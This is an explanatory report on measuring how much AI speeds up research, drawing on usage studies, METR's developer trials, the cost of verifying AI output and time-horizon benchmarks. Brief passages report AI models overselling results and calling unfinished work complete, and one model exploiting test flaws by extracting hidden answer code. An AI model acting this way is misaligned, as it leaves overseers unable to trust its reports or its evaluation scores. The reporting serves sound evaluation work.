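Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) tries to estimate a speedup from a list of research tasks. Benjamin Jones, whose model of research bottlenecks appears earlier, is one of its three lead authors. The study covers 207,049 research sessions with Claude in August and September 2026, all from individual subscriptions. A language model assigned each session to one of 7,262 tasks in SciNet, a taxonomy of scientific work in 34 fields. The rest of the analysis uses a survey of 528 researchers and an economic model.

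According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, AI could take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new project, with a median of 38%, if scientists made full use of its present abilities. These percentages estimate the delegable share, the fraction of research work, weighted by human time, that people can usefully hand to AI. Full use would multiply research output by 1.96 in computer science and 2.02 in statistics. If AI could do every non-physical step, output in these fields would be 15 to 16 times as high. By Amdahl's law, output doubles when AI does about half of the hours in each project, and a sixteenfold gain would leave people with about 6% of the original work.

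新智元 converts the median saving of 38% into nearly two days of a five-day week, which is too high for most scientists. SciNet estimates that researchers spend 63% of their time on teaching, peer review and other work outside research. A scientist with that schedule would save about two-thirds of a day a week.

The estimate depends on a language model's judgement of which tasks AI can do. Usage data offers some support for this judgement. Scientists used Claude for tasks in the top fifth for AI ability two to four times as much as those tasks' share of research time would suggest, and hardly used it for tasks in the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work. But people may use AI for a task without saving much time on it.

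Language models also built the taxonomy, estimated how long its tasks take, and sorted the sessions. When the researchers tested the sorting on 5,000 artificial transcripts, it identified the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The results for broad categories barely changed when the researchers kept only the sessions the model had sorted confidently. Anthropic presents the gains as scenarios based on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

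The study concerns science in general, and most of computer science isn't AI research. Specialists in AI and machine learning are unusually heavy users. They make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but account for 15.2% of the Claude Code sessions, so twofold might be too low for them. On the other hand, a count of researchers' hours leaves out the time spent waiting for chips. With Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute, a researcher uplift of 2 gives a progress multiplier of about 1.5, and an uplift of 16 gives about 4.6. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is only 0.5, an uplift of 16 gives a multiplier of 2.1.

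### Dependence, new tasks and research taste

Researchers often can't use the time AI saves on one task immediately, because one task depends on another. Adding up the hours saved on separate tasks ignores this. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent verifying AI's output. An AI that doubles the number of good hypotheses contributes little until someone has the equipment and time to test them.

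Doing one task can also teach a researcher something they need for another. Owen's interviews raised the possibility that researchers need to know the details of an implementation to plan the next step. If so, handing the coding to AI saves programming time but makes planning slower or worse.

The list of tasks also changes. People who work with agents write instructions for them and check what they produce, and neither task appears in a breakdown of research from before AI. Other tasks may disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarises the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they can share results in other ways. An AI that can't write a good memo might therefore be closer to automating research than its score on a task list suggests.

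An AI that is bad at carrying out whole research projects can still speed them up. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* recommends looking at how quickly a researcher gets from an idea to a result. Agents that turn rough instructions into code, notice anomalies and alert the researcher when a run goes wrong can greatly shorten that time, even if they never have a good idea of their own.

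Research taste is the hardest activity to fit into a breakdown by time. It is the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, so that researchers learn more from each unit of compute. The choice may take an afternoon, so making it instantly would save little time, but making it better can raise the value of all the coding, computing and analysis that follow.

*AI 2027*'s simulation represents taste with a number, $T$. A team with taste $T$ draws $T$ experiments at random and runs the one expected to give the largest improvement for the time it takes. In a lognormal distribution of value, most experiments are modest and a few are very good. If experiments follow this distribution and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 2.7, the best of ten is typically about 4.7 times as valuable as the median experiment, and the best of a hundred about 12 times. The gain requires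 no extra chips, but each further improvement in taste is worth less than the one before.

AI companies don't yet have a reliable way to train research taste. They could reward a model for ideas that turn out well, but good outcomes are rare and arrive long after the idea. People disagree about how soon AI will acquire taste, so Epoch AI divided the tasks that depend on it more finely than the others.

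## Controlled experiments on developers and researchers

Randomised trials are a more direct way to measure how much AI speeds up work than usage data or lists of tasks, which show only what people hand over to AI. Researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, so that differences in people's enthusiasm for AI or in task difficulty are less likely to bias the comparison. Most of the relevant trials concern programming, so they are mainly evidence about the first steps between speeding up a task and speeding up a research programme.

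Trials usually report the change in the time a task takes. A task that takes 50% less time goes twice as fast, and one that takes 19% more time goes at 0.84 times its old speed.

### Early trials of code assistants

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tested assistants that suggested code as a programmer typed, and mostly found large gains. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work. Peng and colleagues found that AI cut the time spent on a coding task by 56%, and Paradis and colleagues found a 21% cut in a company trial. Weber and colleagues found that programmers with AI met a task's requirements at a 65% higher rate.

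The 56% figure comes from an experiment in which programmers wrote a very basic web server to pass tests they could see. Few programmers do this kind of work day to day, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs. Other researchers studied people's ordinary work and found output gains of 14% to 51%, but they measured output by counting lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests (proposed changes that a project's members can review before merging). A programmer can raise all of these counts by writing wordier code or splitting one change into two.

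### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted real tasks and a measure that AI couldn't inflate. They paid 16 experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. On average, the developers had worked on these projects for five years and made 1,500 commits to them. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions.

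Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting up anything that would take more than two hours. They also forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they didn't expect it to help. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, among the strongest models of early 2025. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

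The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The raw average was 34% longer with AI allowed, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The 19% figure corrects for this.

The slowdown was unexpected. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Becker and colleagues also described the experiment to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, who predicted average savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

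The developers thought their tasks had taken 0.8 times as long with AI, but they had actually taken 1.19 times as long, so the developers overestimated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5. Even if the true effect was at the most favourable end of the interval, they overestimated it by more than a quarter. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the results (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without), so they were not bad at judging time in general. They may have misjudged the speedup because nobody does the same task twice. A developer who fixes a bug in two hours with AI has to imagine how long it would have taken without AI, and later surveys of AI researchers ask for the same kind of guess.

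Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them down most on the issues they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and AI didn't pick up their unwritten conventions. Its output was often unreliable, so developers lost time checking and repairing it. They were also too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. Several of these explanations suggest AI would have done better on new projects or on code the developers didn't know.

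Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, though it is a common objection because only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Cheating doesn't explain the slowdown either, as Becker and colleagues found only three cases in 54 screen recordings.

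Other objections are harder to dismiss. People who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to take part. Developers also wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so it may have made their tasks bigger. If some of the additional code was useful, the trial didn't count everything the developers gained from the extra time. But developers who reported that their tasks had grown slowed down less than the others.

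It is also unclear how far the result applies to other developers. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumes that the effect of AI differs between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeat trials could plausibly find anything from AI cutting task time by 55% to AI almost tripling it, and the probability that AI slowed developers down on average falls to between 66% and 79%. Much of this uncertainty comes from the assumption, since a single trial can't show how much results vary between settings. But the sample was narrow, with 16 people working on code they knew very well, so the result is better evidence about them than about programmers in general.

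### Why the follow-up failed

In August 2025 METR started a second experiment to see whether newer tools had changed the result. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some with smaller or newer projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole task instead of suggesting a few lines of code. In February 2026 METR published the raw results and explained why it did not trust them.

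| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The returning developers seem to have gone from a slowdown to a speedup, although the later interval still includes no effect. The estimated speedup for the new developers is lower than for the returning developers, which is a little surprising. If the large, familiar projects in the first trial limited AI's usefulness, the new developers should have gained more, because their projects were smaller and newer. The intervals are wide enough that the difference could be chance.

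The main problem was that a growing share of developers said they wouldn't do half of their work without AI, even though METR would pay them to work on tasks of their own choosing. The developers who expected the most from AI therefore tended not to take part, which probably made the measured speedup too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so they gave up less money by refusing. This also lowered the estimate, though METR thinks that higher expectations of AI mattered more than pay.

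Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks also makes the measured speedup too small.

METR points out that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. But a few missing tasks can matter a lot if AI speeds them up greatly. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take four hours by hand, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. A trial that includes only the first nine would show a speedup of 1.04 times. All ten take 56 hours by hand and about 37 with AI, a speedup of 1.5 times. That figure could be too high, though, because the tenth may be a "Cadillac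 task" that the developer would never have done by hand.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most had a speedup of about 25%. So developers had some idea of where AI would help, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks bias the result. But 12% is still small, so for the true speedup to be very large, the tasks that developers held back must have been quite unlike even the most promising ones they submitted, as the 20-hour example would be.

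Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI was too low, which again makes the speedup look smaller than it was.

Some flaws could bias the results in either direction. Developers who used agents often started one and then worked on something else while it ran, which made it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slower than it was, while counting only the time spent on instructions may leave out the effort of switching between tasks, which makes AI look faster. Some developers also said that the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI, so their times with and without AI were not for equivalent work.

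METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The conclusion also rests partly on conversations with participants, which are weak evidence because participants in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

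### Comparing two models on a fixed task

METR considered several new designs. One was to run shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept work without AI. Another was to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise. A third was to give everyone the same task, as the early trials did. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for which the research organisation RAND interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies, also describes standardised task libraries as one of the solutions that researchers are developing.

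METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had AI and worked on the same task. Participants were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both made by Anthropic, and had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of data.) Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

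This design avoids much of what went wrong in the follow-up. Nobody had to work without AI, so the people who depend on it most had less reason to refuse to take part. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, since there was only one. METR also counted active human time rather than elapsed time, so time an agent spent running in the background didn't count toward a participant's eight hours.

However, the pilot has no group without AI, so the 1.8 only compares people's speed with Fable 5 to their speed with Opus 4.6. The total benefit of Fable 5 depends on how much Opus 4.6 already helped. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would have been alone, Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as the tools of early 2025 slowed the open-source developers, Fable 5 made them only 1.5 times as fast. We can't take Opus 4.6's effect on this task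 from the earlier trials because they tested other models on other work.

The ratio also depends on which result METR uses as the target. In optimisation work, progress usually slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose that people with Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing in their last three hours. A slightly better result with Fable 5 after five hours would then count as a saving of three hours, even though the two scripts would run at nearly the same speed. An earlier target, such as the result with Opus 4.6 after four hours, could give quite a different ratio.

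The task is real research engineering, and a faster script lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. But the task has a single goal that anyone can check by timing the script, and AI tends to do well on tasks like that. Participants also didn't have to decide whether the script was worth optimising.

A study of ordinary programming found much less difference between models. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, a later model than the one in METR's pilot. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these users on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who never used Fable 5. The share of the users' pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. This was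 a natural experiment rather than a randomised trial, but the users didn't choose when to lose access.

The share of merged pull requests is a poor measure of productivity here. Before Fable 5 came out, 93% of these developers' pull requests were already merged within a week, so a better model had little room to raise the figure. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, 95% of the merges were made by the person who wrote the change, usually without anyone else's approval. After access returned, only 27% of the users' pull requests named Fable 5, so the comparison is partly between Opus 4.8 and itself.

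Hua's second measure is more informative. Across six other upgrades of Anthropic's models in 2026, developers who switched to the new model got 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than developers who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. If every pull request contained the same amount of work, this would rule out anything close to a 1.8-fold gain from those upgrades. But people with a better model may take on bigger changes, or finish the same number in fewer hours. The pilot fixed the task and the working hours, so it could detect a gain that a count of pull requests might miss. For the same reason, the 1.8-fold gain may be far larger than the gain on the mix of tasks developers choose themselves.

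### What the trials can show about laboratories

AI companies differ from open-source projects in ways that mostly make AI tools more useful. AI slowed the developers in the 2025 trial most on the issues they knew best, and a fast-growing laboratory has many people who are new to parts of its code. Researchers also write some code for a single experiment, and that code doesn't have to meet the standards of a mature public project. Staff at AI companies have practised with agents for much longer than the 30 to 50 hours over which Becker and colleagues looked for signs of learning. They can let agents generate far more text per task than the trial's developers did, and they have internal tools and unreleased models that no outside trial can test.

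The average speedup across developers may also be the wrong figure for a laboratory. If a few researchers who are exceptionally good at directing agents produce much of the progress, their speedup matters more than the typical one. The 2025 trial was too small to give a good estimate of their speedup, and the follow-up probably missed many of them.

Other differences mean that a speedup in a trial overstates the effect on a laboratory's progress. The trials leave out choosing what to try, interpreting ambiguous results and waiting for chips. Even if switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 made a laboratory's researchers 1.8 times as fast at everything they do, which is unlikely, algorithmic progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast, using Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute.

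A laboratory could run better trials than outsiders can. Taking AI away from its staff would be expensive and would probably meet the same resistance as METR's follow-up, but the laboratory could give randomly chosen teams a new model a few weeks before everyone else. Repeating this with each new model would produce a series of ratios like the 1.8. Multiplying them together, starting from a model that barely helped, would estimate the total benefit. The errors would multiply too, so if each of four ratios were 20% too high, the total would be about twice the true figure. People would also give AI different kinds of work over time, so the first and last ratios might describe quite different tasks.

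Outsiders would still have trouble checking the results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's staff a high level of access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

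## Time spent checking and repairing AI's work

The developers in METR's 2025 trial worked more slowly with AI partly because they kept having to check and repair its output. Verification overhead is the time people spend instructing AI and checking, debugging and redoing its work. An AI that writes code in a few minutes may therefore save its user very little time.

### A formula for the overhead

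Suppose a developer describes a task to AI, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the task by hand. On average, the human time this takes is

$$T = p + r + (1-q)\,R$$

where $p$ is the time spent on prompting, $r$ is the time spent on review, $q$ is the probability that the work is usable, and $R$ is the time the task takes by hand. The speedup is $R/T$. The table applies the formula to a task that takes 60 minutes by hand and 5 minutes to describe.

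| Review time | Success rate | Expected human time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100% | 20 minutes | 3.0 |
| 15 minutes | 70% | 38 minutes | 1.6 |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 53 minutes | 1.1 |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 65 minutes | 0.9 |

AI saves time only if $q$ is greater than $(p+r)/R$. With 15 minutes of review, it has to succeed more than a third of the time, and with 30 minutes, more than 58% of the time. Even an AI that never fails can make this task at most three times as fast if someone spends 15 minutes checking its work. The imaginary laboratory's coding uplift of 3 therefore requires that prompting, review and repair together take no more than a third of the original coding time.

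The formula leaves out repairs, waiting time and missed mistakes. People often repair a bad result instead of starting again, which takes less time. Waiting for the AI adds to the human time if the developer has nothing else to do. If the reviewer in the second row misses one failure in five, and each missed failure adds five hours of work later, the expected time rises from 38 minutes to 52 and the speedup falls to about 1.1.

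### How developers spent their time

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in each stretch of about ten seconds in screen recordings from the 2025 trial. In 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI's output and 4% waiting for it. On a two-hour task, that would be about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 minutes of waiting.

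These shares could account for most of the 19% slowdown. When a task takes 19% longer, the extra time is 16% of the new total, and reviewing and waiting come to 13%. Developers also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often. If prompting and the added idle time took up only a few more percentage points, AI saved the developers very little of their usual work. The 9% for reviewing may leave out some of the time they spent on AI's mistakes, because debugging had a separate label.

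Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that AI proposed in Cursor. After rejecting one, some tried a new prompt and others gave up. One spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem, then discarded everything and wrote the code by hand. Accepted code also took time, with 75% of the developers saying they read every line of it and 56% saying they often had to make major changes. After a colleague reviewed the finished work, developers spent another 15 minutes on it if they had been allowed to use AI and 9 minutes if they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

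### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

Benchmarks for coding agents usually count a task as solved if the code passes automated tests. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. Its code passed the project developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge. Even the four that passed the developers' tests didn't include adequate tests of their own, and most had formatting problems or poor documentation.

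METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these pull requests mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original developers took 78 minutes on average to do the tasks from scratch. If prompting and review took another 20 minutes, the agent would speed up the work by a factor of about 1.3 overall, and 1.7 when its code passed the tests. Real repairs probably take longer, because METR's staff could compare the agent's code with a finished human version.

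METR (2026) repeated the comparison with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for three open-source projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports, and most of the AI code had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after allowing for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had bugs or broke other code, while others were correct but badly written.

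A forecaster who uses benchmark scores as $q$ will therefore overestimate the speedup. If the score is 60% and prompting and review take 20 minutes, a 60-minute task seems to go 1.4 times as fast. If only half of the passing code is usable, $q$ is 30% and the task takes slightly longer than it would by hand. The true speedup is usually between these two estimates, since developers can often fix code that isn't ready to merge.

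Both studies probably understate what AI can do for a laboratory now. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some research code doesn't have to meet such high standards. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, 76% of the company's most open-ended coding sessions succeeded without correction in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. That increase would turn a slight slowdown into a 1.7x speedup on a 60-minute task that needs 20 minutes of prompting and review. But a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, so the figures may include work whose flaws it missed.

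### Review queues

On many software teams, a colleague reviews each change before it merges. METR's trial counted only the author's time. If AI cuts the author's work on a change from four hours to two but lengthens the colleague's review from 30 minutes to 45, the author is twice as fast, but the two together are only 1.6 times as fast.

Changes may also have to wait for a reviewer. In the standard model of a queue, a change waits about as long as one review takes if the reviewer is busy half the time, and nine times as long if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. A team with spare reviewers might hardly notice a rise in the number of changes that would cause long delays for a team without them.

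*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Much of the remaining human review was cursory. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

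He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out unnoticed defects or code that is getting harder to maintain.

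Data from public projects seem to contradict the finding about delays. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones in every month of the study, but people reviewed them less often. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports faster merging and more comments for agents' work, though the differences were negligible. Less review could explain part of the faster merging. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they took 22% longer from the first commit to merging or closing.

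Other workplace evidence mostly suggests that the burden of checking and repairing AI's work is growing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers at a large multinational company blamed this burden on larger and more numerous pull requests, lower quality, and submitters who took too little responsibility for their work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a literature review, cites data from the software vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than individual output. These are a vendor's figures, and the rise in bugs is hard to reconcile with the flat rate of reversals that He and colleagues found.

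### Why research results are harder to check than code

Programmers can often write a test for code because they know the right output in advance, but researchers run experiments to find out something nobody knows yet. If an agent reports that a new training method improves a model, the apparent improvement could come from a bug in the evaluation. To check the result, someone has to read the code, look at the data and decide whether the comparison was fair, which can take nearly as long as doing the experiment.

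Some checks also require compute. Suppose a new method raises a model's score by one point, and identical training runs with different random starting values typically differ by about one point. To be reasonably confident that the gain is real, a researcher needs about eight runs with the new method and eight without it. A faster reviewer doesn't reduce that number, so checking results uses compute that could otherwise go to testing new ideas.

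A result can also be correct but not useful, just as code can pass its tests but not be fit to merge. In a demonstration that Anthropic describes, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in a week, and the agents closed 97%. But it took further experiments at larger scale to find out that the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

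AI's reports on its own work are least reliable when the work is hardest to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their results, play down problems and report unfinished work as complete, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. Experiments that rely on a false result may fail too, so missing a failure in research can waste far more time than the five hours in the earlier example.

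Scientists in other fields report similar problems. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites a survey that Codreanu and colleagues ran for Google's *AI in Science*. In that survey, 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The average saving was nearly seven hours a week, and a quarter of that is about an hour and three-quarters, so most of the benefit remains. The survey may overstate AI use, because its respondents came from online panels.

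The effort needed to check work also varies by field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a protein in a laboratory to confirm what it does. AI research covers much of this range. Timing a script shows whether it runs faster, but testing a claim about how a much larger model will behave may require an expensive training run.

### Whether checking will get cheaper

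AI can do some of the checking itself. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that caused past incidents on its website. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that review with several agents working together was associated with shorter delays. Agents already take part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to a GitHub figure cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*.

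AI reviewers also create work, because someone has to read their comments. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests with 14% more comments on each, or about a quarter more comments in total. At the multinational company, developers who used AI review didn't report that keeping up was easier.

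Two reviewers help most when they miss different errors. If each independently misses a fifth of errors, together they miss one in 25, but if they miss the same errors, the second catches nothing new. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that errors in automated safety research will be correlated because the agents share weights and training data. The same concern applies when one copy of a model checks another's experiment. Using different models, or checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, should reduce the problem.

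Better tests are one way to check AI's work, and AI makes them easier to write. But tests can accept wrong code or reject correct code. OpenAI points out that the tests in coding benchmarks sometimes reject valid solutions because they were written for one particular change. It also says such flaws are easier to detect now than they were a short time ago.

Running several agents in parallel, as METR (2026) reports many developers now do, mostly eliminates the time spent waiting for them. But in the 38-minute case above, all 38 minutes are human time, so one person can handle at most 12 or 13 such tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running. That limit rises only if AI succeeds more often or people check less. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes.

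People who check AI's work less may also understand it less. Engineers at Salesforce found that reviewers of large AI-written changes had to infer the purpose of the changes from disconnected pieces, and spent more time moving between files than thinking about what the code did. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

Losing familiarity with the code can make AI look more useful than it is. For example, a developer might spend 20 minutes prompting AI and reviewing its work, then do the task by hand in the 30% of cases where AI fails. If the task takes 60 minutes by hand, the expected time with AI is 38 minutes, a speedup of 1.6. If the developer no longer knows the code and would need 90 minutes by hand, the expected time with AI rises to 47 minutes, but the measured speedup rises to 1.9 because the developer has slowed down even more without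 AI.

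## Task-length benchmarks and the share of work AI can take over

AI saves little time on tasks it usually fails, and it fails far more often on long tasks than on short ones. METR uses this pattern to measure an AI's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the AI completes it at a given success rate, usually 50%. Combining the horizon with a breakdown of researchers' time by task length gives a rough estimate of the share of their work that they could delegate to AI.

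### How METR measures a time horizon

METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. When METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

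An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $P(t)$ is the predicted chance of success, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two points imply that $k$ is about 0.58, which is a gentle slope. The curve predicts success on about 70% of one-hour tasks and still on more than 20% of 40-hour tasks, but it reaches 95% only for tasks of about two minutes. The two-minute figure is very uncertain, since a few faulty short tasks could change it a lot.

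Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works on its own for five hours, as people often assume. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

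### A faster trend and a benchmark near its limit

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the historical doubling time at about 210 days, or seven months, with shorter doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. Horizons grow by a factor of 3.3 in a year if they double every seven months, and by a factor of 8 if they double every four.

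Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar speedup in several other measures, starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models easily because they can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that AI progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

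When Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts for 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was Opus 4.5's, at five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the next record holder, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

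These intervals are wide because the newest models can do nearly all of METR's tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on that set.

Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. If horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, so it relied on other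 benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model would not fully automate AI research.

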